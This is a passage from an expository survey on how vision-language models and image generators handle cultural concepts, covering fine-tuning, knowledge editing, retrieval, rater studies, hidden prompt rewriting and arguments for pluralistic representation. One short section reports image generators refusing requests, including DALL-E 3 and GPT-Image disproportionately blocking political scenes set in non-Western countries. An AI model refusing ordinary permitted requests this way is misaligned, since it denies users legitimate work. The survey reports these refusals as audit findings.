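If GPT-4o's filtering worked, memorised norms can't explain these gains. The 4B model may instead have learned when to call behaviour neutral. Since 85% of the pairs contain a neutral picture, this would raise its score considerably without any new knowledge of customs. Its F1 score rose from 41.3 to 62.6 on neutral behaviour and from 12.1 to 29.8 on offensive behaviour, but only from 59.7 to 60.5 on culturally significant behaviour.

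The 4B model improved most on countries in southern and south-eastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where it gained 15 to 25 points, but its score on Argentina fell by 11.5 points. F1 rose less on real photographs than on pictures from an image generator, by 8 points versus 15 for the 4B model and 3 versus 10 for the 8B model. The results cover only Qwen models.

### Editing one concept at a time

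Suppose a model calls a nadaswaram an oboe. Knowledge editing takes one photograph, the question "What is this instrument called?" and the right answer, and adjusts the model until it answers "nadaswaram". Nikandrou and colleagues write the aim as

$$\theta_t=E(\theta_{t-1},k),\qquad \theta_t(k')=\theta_{t-1}(k')\ \text{ for all } k'\neq k$$

where $\theta$ is the model with its weights, $k$ is the piece of knowledge to change and $E$ is the editing method. The second condition requires the model to treat everything else as before. The simplest methods changed 25 to 27 million weights in Qwen3-VL 4B, which is less than 1% of the total.

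The researchers used CulturalBind to check edits in four ways. With the nadaswaram as the example, they are:

- Reliability: the model gives the right name for the photograph used in the edit.
- Generality: it also does so when the question has different wording, or when the photograph shows another nadaswaram.
- Locality: its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, both in text and about other pictures.
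- Portability: it can use what it has learned. In text, it can describe the instrument's flaring bell. Given the photograph, it can answer where people play "this wind instrument" at weddings.

Two of the compared methods train a single component, either the connector or a matrix in the last layer of the language model. MEND uses a second network, trained in advance, to predict weight changes. GRACE stores a correction that applies only when the model's internal state closely matches the one recorded during the edit. WISE keeps an edited copy of one matrix and uses either the copy or the original for each question. IKE leaves the model unchanged and adds 32 worked examples to the prompt.

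These are the results, in whole percentages, for correcting 864 recognition errors in Qwen3-VL 8B, one at a time:

| Method | Same photo | New wording | New photo | Unrelated, text | Unrelated, picture | Related, text | Related, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | 99 | 80 | 23 | 94 | 78 | 21 | 21 |
| Last layer | 100 | 85 | 70 | 80 | 84 | 19 | 16 |
| MEND | 93 | 89 | 86 | 90 | 81 | 18 | 14 |
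| GRACE | 100 | 2 | 6 | 94 | 99 | 21 | 17 |
| WISE (text routing) | 100 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 57 | 17 | 14 |
| IKE | 97 | 96 | 96 | 32 | 30 | 21 | 23 |

All six methods nearly always corrected the answer for the original photograph, but that is weak evidence that the model had learned the concept. GRACE's correction failed almost every time the wording changed. After the connector was trained, the model could name the instrument in one photograph but only occasionally in another. WISE generalised very well, but changed many answers about unrelated pictures. MEND had the best balance in this group, except on the related questions.

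On related questions, scores ranged from 7% to 28% across all methods and the three models tested, and even these figures overstate what editing achieved. Text questions never pass through the connector, so the 21% in the first row must also be the unedited model's score, which no method in the table beat. A sample of answers before and after editing supports this. For Gemma 3 12B (2025), editing corrected 40 answers to related picture questions, made 25 correct answers wrong and left 370 unchanged.

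One possible reason is the timing problem Venhoff and colleagues described, in which a model identifies what is in a picture too late for its early layers to recall facts about it. Most of the edits were in the second half of the language model. Training the connector, which comes before the language model, gave scores 2 to 5 points higher on related picture questions than training the last layer. A user could perhaps avoid the problem by first asking for the instrument's name and then asking about the instrument by that name, but CulturalBind doesn't test this.

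A developer would want to correct many concepts, not one. When Nikandrou and colleagues applied edits in sequence, performance had dropped sharply by the fiftieth. They then checked how well Qwen3-VL 4B remembered its earliest and latest edits. After training of the connector, it got 9% of the earliest quarter right and 54% of the latest quarter. With text-routed WISE, it got 30% and 25%, so the problem there was not forgetting but interference between the edits. (The paper also reports that last-layer training collapsed to near zero after 250 edits in both Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with the 54% that the same method got on the latest quarter, unless that check came earlier in the sequence.)

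Much of this failure comes from adding concepts one after another. *CultureVLM* trained on 19,682 concepts together without a comparable loss, so a developer who knows of 250 errors in a model would probably do better to collect pictures for all of them and fine-tune once.

### How retrieval works

A retrieval system starts with a collection of documents $C$, such as Wikipedia. An encoder turns each passage into a vector in advance. When a user asks question $q$ about picture $I$, the encoder turns these into a vector too, and the system selects the $k$ passages whose vectors lie closest. The model $M$ then answers with the passages in its prompt:

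$$D_k=R(q,I,C),\qquad \text{answer}=M(q,I,D_k)$$

The encoder must match the photograph to the page on the nadaswaram to retrieve it. An encoder trained on few examples of the instrument may return the page on the oboe instead, so retrieval partly moves the recognition problem from the model to the encoder. *CROPE* also showed that a correct page isn't always enough, since most models of 2024 did worse when given a definition.

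### When retrieved text helps and when it harms

*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan et al., 2025) tested retrieval with 11 open models on CVQA and on WorldCuisines, a set of 60,000 questions about dishes. The system added five passages from an April 2025 copy of Wikipedia. These are the results for seven of the models with mmE5, the better of two encoders that use the picture directly. All the models are from 2025 except Pangea (2024).

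| Model | CVQA, alone | CVQA, retrieval | Dishes, alone | Dishes, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangea 7B | 49.0 | 61.9 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 56.3 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 58.5 | 62.0 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 73.5 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.3 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 63.8 |

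Anugraha and colleagues conclude that retrieval consistently helps small models and often harms large ones. The claim about small models is too strong, since Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B both did worse on dishes with retrieval. The choice of encoder mattered more than model size. With the other encoder, B3, scores fell in 21 of 22 comparisons. A third method had a model caption the picture and then searched for the caption, so a caption that called the nadaswaram an oboe would bring up pages about oboes. This method lowered the score in all 22 comparisons.

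To find out why passages do harm, the researchers had a vision-language model rate their relevance from 1 to 5. When given passages rated below 2, models kept only 40% to 60% of the answers they had got right without passages. When given the highest-rated passages, they kept at least 95% of those answers and corrected 80% to 90% of their errors. Larger models changed their answers less with both relevant and irrelevant passages. The researchers suggest that large models gain less from passages because they rely more on the knowledge stored in their parameters.

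That may be true, but simple arithmetic could produce much the same pattern. If a model's unaided accuracy is $a$, it keeps a share $\rho$ of its correct answers and it corrects a share $c$ of its errors, then its accuracy with retrieval is

$$a'=a\rho+(1-a)c$$

If retrieval let every model keep 85.5% of its correct answers and correct 35% of its errors, Gemma 3 4B would go from 59.2 to 64.9 on CVQA and Gemma 3 27B from 74.3 to 72.5, almost exactly as observed. At these rates, retrieval helps models that start below about 71% and harms those that start above it, because a better model has more correct answers to lose and fewer errors to fix. Better passages would raise that threshold.

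Models were also less accurate when given ideal evidence in the local language instead of English. The drop was as large as 32 points for Qwen2.5-VL 32B on languages with little online text. This weakens the case for retrieving local-language documents, even though they may be the only ones that describe a local festival.

The results could also be worse in ordinary use. Anugraha and colleagues built their collection of articles by running searches that included the correct answers, so the collection probably covers the questions unusually well.

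Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RAVENEA*, report a more favourable average effect of retrieval. They paired pictures from eight countries with English Wikipedia articles, had people judge which articles were culturally relevant, and used the judgements to train retrievers. The best retriever, based on CLIP, ranked a relevant article first 72% of the time, up from 61% before training. Across 17 models, including GPT-4.1 (2025), retrieval improved performance by an average of 6% on questions and 11% on captions. Smaller models tended to benefit more, and the effect varied widely between countries.

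The gain on captions is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues introduced RegionScore, a caption measure that checks only whether the caption names the right country or uses a word such as "Nigerian". A model given an article about Nigeria can easily do this without recognizing what the picture shows. RegionScore agreed with human judgements better than standard caption scores did, but the correlation was only 0.44.

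Both studies search fixed copies of Wikipedia, so they don't measure what live web search would add. Image search might help with the hardest step in retrieval by matching a photograph of a nadaswaram to a captioned one. In CulturalVQA, names from Google Lens helped a language model that had no access to the images.

### Cost, coverage and durability

Researchers have tried both fine-tuning and retrieval on Pangea, which allows a rough comparison. Fine-tuning on CulturalGround raised its CVQA score from 56.9 to 59.1, while retrieval raised it from 49.0 to 61.9. The different starting scores show that the two studies tested the model differently, and the retrieval study used its favourable collection of articles. Still, retrieval did at least as well without any further training.

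Fine-tuning CulturalPangea took 720 hours on H100 processors, not counting the use of large models to prepare the data. Editing takes much less computing. All the editing evaluations in CulturalBind, which covered thousands of edits, took about 360 hours on one H100. Retrieval needs little setup, but for every question the system has to search and the model has to read the extra passages.

CulturalGround covers concepts with a Wikidata entry and a picture, and the retrieval systems cover concepts with a Wikipedia article, so both tend to miss the least documented ones. Editing a model requires only a name and a photograph, which a community could supply for an instrument that nobody has described online. A community could also write its own pages for a retrieval system, which would avoid the damage that repeated edits do.

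Retrieval also lasts longer than fine-tuning or editing, because a developer can reuse the same collection with the next model but has to repeat the other two for each new one. Anyone who finds a mistake in the collection can correct the page.

The editing experiments covered only models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning experiments only models with 4 to 13 billion. The retrieval experiments covered a wider range, including open models of up to 78 billion parameters and GPT-4.1. Even the largest of those open models is small next to the best open models of 2026, such as Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. Such models start with more cultural knowledge, so the arithmetic above suggests that they would need better retrieved passages to improve at all.

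## Image generators and systems in everyday use

An image generator takes a description and returns a picture, the reverse of what a vision-language model does. Both learn mostly from captioned web images, so rare concepts are likely to be hard to draw as well as to name.

An image generator can fail by drawing the wrong object or a generic substitute for the right one. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows both failures with banku, a Ghanaian food that the paper classes as a dumpling. Given only the name, the generator drew a bank. Given the name and "from Ghana", it drew a man. When the prompt also explained that banku is a type of dumpling, it drew a dumpling, but a Ghanaian rater said that it looked generic. A generator can also draw the same version of a culture every time, which becomes visible only across many pictures. *Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024)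 gives the example of the prompt "Image of Nigerian dish", which produced little of the variety in Nigerian cooking.

### Ratings by people from each country

For their benchmark CUBE, Kannen and colleagues collected about 300,000 dishes, landmarks, garments and art forms from eight countries, using Wikidata and GPT-4. They chose 1,000 for testing, favouring those with many Google results in their own country, so the test leaves out the rarest concepts. Three raters from each country then scored pictures by Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL (both 2023) from 1 to 5. Faithfulness is how well the picture matches the named thing, and realism is how much it looks like a photograph. These are averages over the three subjects:

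| Country | Faithfulness, Imagen 2 | Faithfulness, SDXL | Realism, Imagen 2 | Realism, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| USA | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| India | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Italy | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Japan | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Brazil | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Nigeria | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Kannen and colleagues report lower scores for countries of the Global South, naming Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria. India and Japan don't fit this pattern, with Japan scoring about as low as Nigeria.

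Each country had its own raters, so low scores could reflect strict raters rather than a weak model. The realism scores offer a rough check. Nigerian raters scored realism higher than American raters did but faithfulness more than a point lower, so general strictness is unlikely to explain Nigeria's low faithfulness scores. It could explain Japan's scores, which are low on both measures.

CuRe covers more countries with fewer concepts. It has 300 concepts from 64 countries, divided equally between food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and famous people. For each concept, Rege and colleagues hired three people of the matching nationality to rate pictures by Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) and FLUX.1 dev (2024). The raters scored how likely it was that each picture showed the named concept, and the averages were 2.2, 2.5 and 2.3 out of 5, respectively.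 The newer generators were barely better than the one from 2022, although in general comparisons of picture quality, where people choose between two pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time.

The difference between the Global North and the Global South was also small, at most 0.24 points. FLUX.1 scored 3.0 on North American concepts and about 2.3 on European, African and Asian ones. As in the recognition tests, European concepts had no consistent advantage.

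Small differences between regions are hard to interpret with three raters per item, especially because some raters understood the questions differently. When a generator drew a fjord instead of a Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, one Norwegian rated the image 1 for how well it represented Norway, and another rated it 5 while noting that it didn't show a bunad.

Rege and colleagues also counted how often each name appears in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. Foods whose names appeared more often got better ratings (a correlation of 0.59), consistent with the frequency studies of recognition, but for art the correlation was only 0.04.

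### Measuring repetition

To measure whether a generator keeps drawing the same thing, Kannen and colleagues give it an open prompt such as "Image of tourist landmarks" and match each of eight pictures to the real thing it most resembles. They then calculate

$$\text{diversity}=\bar{s}\cdot\frac{V}{N},\qquad V=\exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures, $\bar{s}$ is their average quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_c$ is the share that come from country $c$. (This is the version that treats two pictures as alike if they come from the same country.) $V$ is the effective number of countries. If seven pictures show Italian landmarks and one shows a Japanese landmark, $V$ is about 1.5. If four countries have two pictures each, it is 4.

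The measure can overstate variety, because it counts a generic temple towards whichever country's temple it most resembles. A related diversity score in CuRe had almost no correlation with people's ratings of individual pictures. This doesn't invalidate the measure, since variety and accuracy are different, but a model can score high by making eight different mistakes.

### What communities look for in a picture

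A developer can't tell from a rating of 2 out of 5 what is wrong with a picture. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) therefore develops yes/no criteria from workshops with nine people from Tamil Nadu, eight from Kerala and ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK. Participants discussed whether pictures of familiar objects were fit to show the public, and the points they agreed on became the criteria.

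All three groups cared about whether the object would work and whether people could mistake it for something else. People from Tamil Nadu wanted a mridangam, a South Indian drum, to have the leather straps that tune it. Blind participants objected to guide canes that looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use.

The researchers then applied the criteria to 50 pictures of each object, made by five generators released between 2023 and 2025. They had GPT-4o (2024) judge the pictures by the same criteria. The last column shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the human verdict.

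| Object | Met every criterion | Accepted by GPT-4o | GPT-4o agreed with human | "Reject all" would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Kasavu saree (white and gold garment) | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

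These success rates are low partly because a picture fails if it misses a single criterion, and each object has eight criteria on average. A generator that met each of eight criteria 75% of the time, independently, would meet them all in only 10% of its pictures. A picture that fails can therefore still be mostly right. GPT Image-1 (2025) failed on the mridangam mainly because it added decorative patterns to the drum's body. DALL-E 3, FLUX.1 and the Stable Diffusion models all made the more serious error of leaving out the black disc on the drumhead, which gives the drum its tone.

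The criteria also leave out anything the participants strongly disagreed about, such as red tape on a guide cane. They were divided on a third of the workshop pictures.

Rejecting every picture would have matched or beaten GPT-4o's agreement of 78% to 88% for five of the six objects. Only about a third of the mridangam pictures GPT-4o accepted met all the criteria. Other automatic judges have similar problems. Rege and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) overlooked culture-specific details. In *Culture in Action* (2025), which tests pictures of social activities, standard measures of how well a picture fits its prompt had correlations below 0.15 with human scores.

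Training a judge model on local ratings may help. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tested this with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. One representative from each rated up to 300 generated pictures, and the researchers trained a small open model on the ratings. On new pictures, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the representative's ratings rose from about zero to between 0.22 and 0.50. Used as a filter, the model let through 20% to 50% of the pictures the representative had rated as bad, compared with 95% to 100% before training, but it discarded 10% to 31% of the good ones. Each judge reflects only one person's ratings, and the study concerns how people want to appear in pictures rather than whether an object is correct.

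### A hidden step that rewrites the prompt

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image generator receives it, for example by translating it or adding detail. Users typically can't turn this off, and the web versions don't show them the new prompt. The tests so far assume that the generator receives the prompt as the user typed it.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step in DALL-E 3 (January 2025), Imagen 4 (March 2026) and GPT-Image-1.5 (April 2026). Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short descriptions of everyday scenes, such as "a living room". Each description appears once in English with no place named and once for each of 31 language-place pairs (for example, "a living room in Italy" written in Italian), for a total of 8,960 prompts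 in 15 languages. The researchers collected the rewritten prompts through the companies' interfaces for software developers.

They first measured how far naming a place moved the rewritten prompt from the version with no place:

$$\text{markedness}=1-\cos(e_0,e_c)$$

Here $e_0$ and $e_c$ are vectors that represent the meaning of the two rewritten prompts. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Urman and colleagues conclude that the systems treat the United States as the closest to a default. That may be right, but the American prompts were in English, like the baseline, so language and translation could explain some of the difference. A prompt about Finland should also lead to a somewhat different picture.

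The added words are stronger evidence. For each place, the researchers identified the ten words that the rewriting step added most distinctively. For the Swiss and Finnish prompts that scored worst, at least one of the ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts, whatever the subject. The rewriting step added "snow" and "birch" to Finnish scenes even when the prompt was about politics or advertising. It also added "chalet" and "fondue" to Swiss scenes, "pyramid" and "sphinx" to Egyptian ones, and "sombrero" and "mariachi" to Mexican ones.

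Urman and colleagues call this flattening. Their flattening score averages the share of prompts that received one of the ten words with the share of all added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Their summary emphasises non-Western and non-Anglophone places, but Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest.

That ranking depends on how they combine the two numbers. The arithmetic mean doesn't penalise uneven scores, although they write that they chose it for that purpose. A place with scores of 0.95 and 0.15 gets 0.55, ahead of a place with 0.45 on both. A geometric mean would give the uneven place 0.38 and reverse the order. The Swiss and Finnish scores are uneven in this way, so the percentages of affected prompts are more informative than the ranking.

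### Isolating the rewriting step

An image generator might draw the same stereotypes without stereotyped words in the prompt, so Urman and colleagues tested whether rewriting the prompt caused them. They used two open generators that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning (2024) and FLUX.2 dev (2025). They gave each generator the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and the versions that GPT-Image had rewritten, with all other settings the same. The generator's own bias affects both pictures, so a consistent difference between them must come from the rewriting. Qwen2.5-VL (2025) described each picture, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions.

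The rewritten prompts raised the average flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. Words such as "kangaroo" and "outback" for Australia, or "cobblestone" and "pub" for the United Kingdom, were distinctive only in descriptions of the pictures from rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception because the generators drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

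A researcher who tested FLUX.2 alone, using the user's own words, would see few kangaroos and might conclude that it handles Australia well. A developer who checked only the finished pictures would see the kangaroos but not that they came from the rewritten prompt, and might then retrain the generator, which would not fix the problem.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the stereotyping in the commercial products comes from rewriting, since their generators may respond differently to the same words. Only 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in the descriptions of those products' pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest must have come from the generator or the model describing the pictures. Outside the four English-language cases, the researchers repeated the test only for Switzerland, where rewriting again had an effect beyond that of the language.

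Removing the rewriting step could also make images of rare concepts worse. The generator needed extra words to draw banku as food, and *Culture-TRIP* (2025) rewrites prompts to add cultural background and visual details because naming the country is often not enough. WORLDVIEW's prompts describe ordinary scenes, so it doesn't test whether rewriting helps with rare concepts such as the nadaswaram. A good rewriting step would add a description of the nadaswaram but leave a prompt for an Australian living room unchanged.

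### Harm to users

In user studies, people found many of these pictures wrong and sometimes hurtful. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) worked with people from South Asia and concluded in *AI's Regimes of Representation* that image generators can reproduce an outsider's view of their cultures. In the workshops held by Johnson and colleagues, blind participants were disappointed by pictures that turned their equipment into objects for sighted people.

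Strong offence seems to be uncommon, at least for pictures of objects and events. In CuRe, the average offensiveness rating ranged from 1.3 to 1.6 out of 5, depending on the generator and whether the concept came from the Global North or South. An average can hide a few very offensive pictures, though, and some studies remove those before anyone rates them. The researchers working with the disability organisations, for example, removed pictures of deformed bodies to spare the raters.

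Audits also record refusals directly. In the WORLDVIEW audit, DALL-E 3 returned no picture for 152 of the 8,960 prompts, even after repeated attempts. DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image disproportionately blocked political scenes set in non-Western or authoritarian countries. In CuRe, DALL-E 3 refused 17% of requests, but about two-thirds of those refusals were for pictures of famous people and are weak evidence about culture.

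Blind users are probably the people most exposed to errors from models that describe pictures, because they can't check a description against the photograph. In *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) surveyed what people want from such descriptions and tested models on culture-specific photographs taken by blind people. The results were promising overall, but the models sometimes described things that weren't there. The study measured the quality of the descriptions but not their effects on people who relied on them.

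The more serious harms are inferred. MLCommons, an industry consortium that is building a safety benchmark with partners in Asia, gives the hypothetical example of a traveller who photographs an unfamiliar bottle in a shop and asks whether the contents are safe to drink. The bottle could hold a local drink, a syrup or cleaning fluid. Models often misidentify such things, so a dangerous answer is plausible. Lost income is also plausible, for instance if a restaurant can't generate a usable picture of its own dishes, but none of these studies measured it.

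The audits also don't show how often users run into the problem. Urman and colleagues write that stereotyped words already enter millions of pictures, but they collected only the results of their own prompts. Except in the English baseline, all of those prompts named a place, and it isn't known how often users do that. The companies could find out from their logs, but outside researchers depend on the access that companies allow, which companies can withdraw. Urman and colleagues also meant to audit xAI's image generator, but xAI stopped providing the rewritten prompts.

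## Arguments for and against pluralistic representation

Pluralistic representation is the goal of designing a model to describe and depict concepts from many cultures, not only the concepts most common in its training data. Developers can't decide whether to adopt this goal from test scores alone. Two people can agree that a model labels the nadaswaram an oboe and still disagree about how much to spend on correcting the error. They may also define the goal differently.

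### Equal accuracy, a minimum standard, or coverage by users

The most demanding version is equal accuracy, where a model recognises every culture's concepts equally well. A minimum standard allows differences but requires some level of accuracy for every culture. A developer could instead divide its effort in proportion to users, so that a culture with ten times as many users gets ten times as many training pictures. Let $a_r$ be the accuracy on concepts of culture $r$, $u_r$ its share of users, $f_r$ its number of pictures, $F$ the total number of pictures and $\tau$ the minimum. The three versions are then

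$$a_r=a_s\ \text{for all } r,s,\qquad a_r\ge\tau\ \text{for all } r,\qquad f_r=u_rF$$

Suppose three communities, each with its own kind of drum, make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a model's users. The developer can afford 100,000 captioned pictures of drums, and accuracy follows the log-linear relation from the training-data studies, with the same invented values as before ($10+12\log_{10}f$). The average in the last column weights each community by its share of users.

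| Rule | Community A (90%) | Community B (9%) | Community C (1%) | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to users | 69.5 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 68.1 |
| Minimum of 55, the rest in proportion | 69.2 | 57.2 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Equal accuracy | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

Dividing the pictures by number of users always gives the highest average accuracy under this formula, because each extra picture of a drum adds less than the one before. But the minimum standard lowers average accuracy by less than 0.2 points and raises the smallest community's by 9 points. Requiring equal accuracy lowers the average by about 4 points.

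Real cases are more complicated, since concepts differ in difficulty and some drums may not appear in enough photographs. The minimum also takes up much of the budget when there are many small communities. If each needs about 5,600 pictures, as community C does, seventeen would use nearly all of it.

Allocating effort in proportion to the number of current users would direct little of it to the places where the model performs worst, because people tend to stop using a model that gives them bad answers. Counting everyone who might use the model would avoid this problem.

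The right standard may depend on the culture and on the stakes of the question. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that cultures may differ in how much they value average performance compared with worst-case performance. The minimum performance required for judging whether an unlabelled bottle is safe to drink from should presumably be much higher than for naming a drum.

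### Knowing a culture and adopting its values

All three standards concern knowledge, while pluralistic alignment, despite its similar name, concerns values and perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model can take on a given perspective, such as that of a particular culture. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

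None of these forms of pluralism fits the task of naming an instrument well. Sorensen and colleagues intend Overton pluralism for questions without a single correct answer, but people can check whether an instrument is a nadaswaram. Matching a population's answers could even make the model worse. If most people in the world would call a nadaswaram an oboe, a model that matched the world's population would usually do so too.

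*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting a model to particular cultures as a popular use of steerable pluralism. A steerable model may need to know about a culture to answer convincingly from its perspective, but a model can have this knowledge without adopting that perspective.

A model can also account for a norm without adopting it. MLCommons gives the example of a user who asks whether to give a clock to a Chinese colleague who is retiring. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for seeing someone off at a funeral, so the better answer mentions that the gift could offend. The model has to account for the phrase but doesn't have to treat clocks as unlucky. However, deciding how strongly to warn the user involves a judgement about manners. Dev and colleagues include respect for local norms in their definition of cultural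 intelligence, so cultural intelligence is a broader goal than pluralistic representation.

Knowledge and values are hard to separate in training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that training a model on more data from a population should help it represent that population's views. Tamil text that includes facts about the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, will also contain opinions about marriage and politics, so a developer who adds it for the facts will probably shift the model's attitudes too. This is less likely with captioned pictures of instruments, because they contain fewer opinions.

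*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgements define success. Whose judgements are used also matters for recognising cultural concepts, since a developer could adopt the definition of a noken used by the Papuans who make these bags instead of Wikipedia's.

### Worse service for some users

The simplest argument for pluralistic representation is that people should not get a worse product because of where they live. Prabhakaran and colleagues list "cultural barriers" as one harm, where a system performs worse for cultures that are often already marginalised. They give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a woomera, an Australian spear thrower. Dev and colleagues add that such gaps can keep communities from the economic benefits of AI and cause safety failures that only someone who knows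 the culture would notice.

This argument supports requiring a minimum level of accuracy more strongly than it supports requiring equal accuracy. Users care whether the model answers their questions, and people in Chennai photograph guitars and bus timetables as well as nadaswarams. A model could therefore be much worse at recognizing South Indian instruments but only slightly worse for the average person in Chennai.

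Dev and colleagues also warn that unequal performance will limit adoption in new markets. Companies therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a moral one, to improve performance for India or Indonesia. The fairness argument matters most for communities too small for companies to serve profitably. These communities would also gain most from a minimum standard and least from a proportional one.

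### Erasure and narrowing

A second argument is that misnaming and omission are harmful even if nobody loses money or gets hurt. Prabhakaran and colleagues use the term "cultural erasure" for the loss of a people's knowledge, history or identity through omission, trivialisation or simplification. Their example is an image generator that draws a mosque when asked to symbolise Islam, which leaves out Islam's art, politics and history. They are especially concerned about pretrained models, because developers build other systems on them and pass on the omissions.

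"Erasure" is a strong word for a single wrong label, since people who play the nadaswaram know what it is. The word fits better if people come to rely on models to learn about the world and the models consistently leave the instrument out. Misnaming and omission also need different remedies. A model that answers "a South Indian wind instrument, but I'm not sure which" avoids misnaming with little downside, but it still omits the instrument's name.

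Widely used models could also make the culture they learn from less varied. If image generators produce generic temples, people post the pictures, and developers train the next models on them, the details of real temples would become rarer in the data. Using CLIP to filter training data could create a similar loop. Sorensen and colleagues add that unfairness increases when many decision makers use the same algorithms, though this does not necessarily apply to what people cook or draw.

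There is some evidence that models settle on one answer where people recognise several. For instance, a model may accept chopsticks as an everyday utensil in China but reject spoons. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 text questions that people from 45 countries and regions helped write about their own cultures, and five people from the relevant place checked each one. In the harder version, a model judges four possible answers separately and must get all four right. The models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on questions with several, a drop of about 29 points. For people, the difference was only 6.1 points.

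Only 142 questions in *CulturalBench* have several correct answers, and a model that always accepts exactly one option will fail all of them. But the argument about narrowing predicts this habit. The argument also depends on such models changing what their users believe, and *CulturalBench* doesn't test, for example, whether users come to think that people in China don't use spoons.

### UNESCO and cultural diversity as a public good

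UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, defended cultural diversity long before today's AI models. Its Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity (2001) calls diversity the common heritage of humanity and compares its importance to that of biodiversity in nature. At a UNESCO conference in 2022, culture ministers described culture as a global public good. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI (2021) encourages states to use AI to preserve heritage, including endangered and Indigenous languages.

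People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, so markets tend to supply too little of it. If cultural diversity is a public good, companies will do less than they should to represent it, even when they serve their own customers well. This is a better argument for public funding of datasets than for a duty on each developer. The argument also assumes that representing a tradition in a model helps keep it alive. A model that can name the nadaswaram might interest a few people in learning to play it, but teachers and audiences surely matter more.

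The 2001 declaration also bars anyone from invoking cultural diversity to infringe human rights. This fits the distinction between knowledge and values, since a model can describe a harmful custom accurately without approving of it.

### The cost to other users

Covering more cultures can reduce accuracy elsewhere. In the training experiments, global data lowered accuracy on common objects by about 2 points, although a larger encoder with more training avoided the loss. Sorensen and colleagues call a model a Pareto improvement if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Such a change is easy to justify if the extra training is affordable. When one group gains and another loses, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each group's score, which experiments can't determine.

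Data can also be expensive or hard to get. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to repeat data labelling across all the world's cultures. Chiu and colleagues found fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh, a country of about 170 million people, on the recruitment platform they used. A developer could find more annotators through local universities or companies, but would have to do so country by country.

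Covering more cultures costs more, which is a good reason to set priorities instead of seeking equal accuracy for everyone. Cost does little to justify doing nothing, however, because the first improvements on a rare concept should be the cheapest.

### Turning cultures into stereotypes

Some critics support serving more cultures but worry about the method. A developer who covers culture country by country might collect forty objects for Kenya and treat them as Kenyan culture. Sorensen and colleagues warn that developers who define groups too broadly when steering a model may reduce people with complex views to stereotypes. AlKhamissi and colleagues add that platforms such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia mostly reflect Western, male and urban users. Adding web data from more countries could therefore represent each country's urban internet users and leave out its rural and Indigenous communities.

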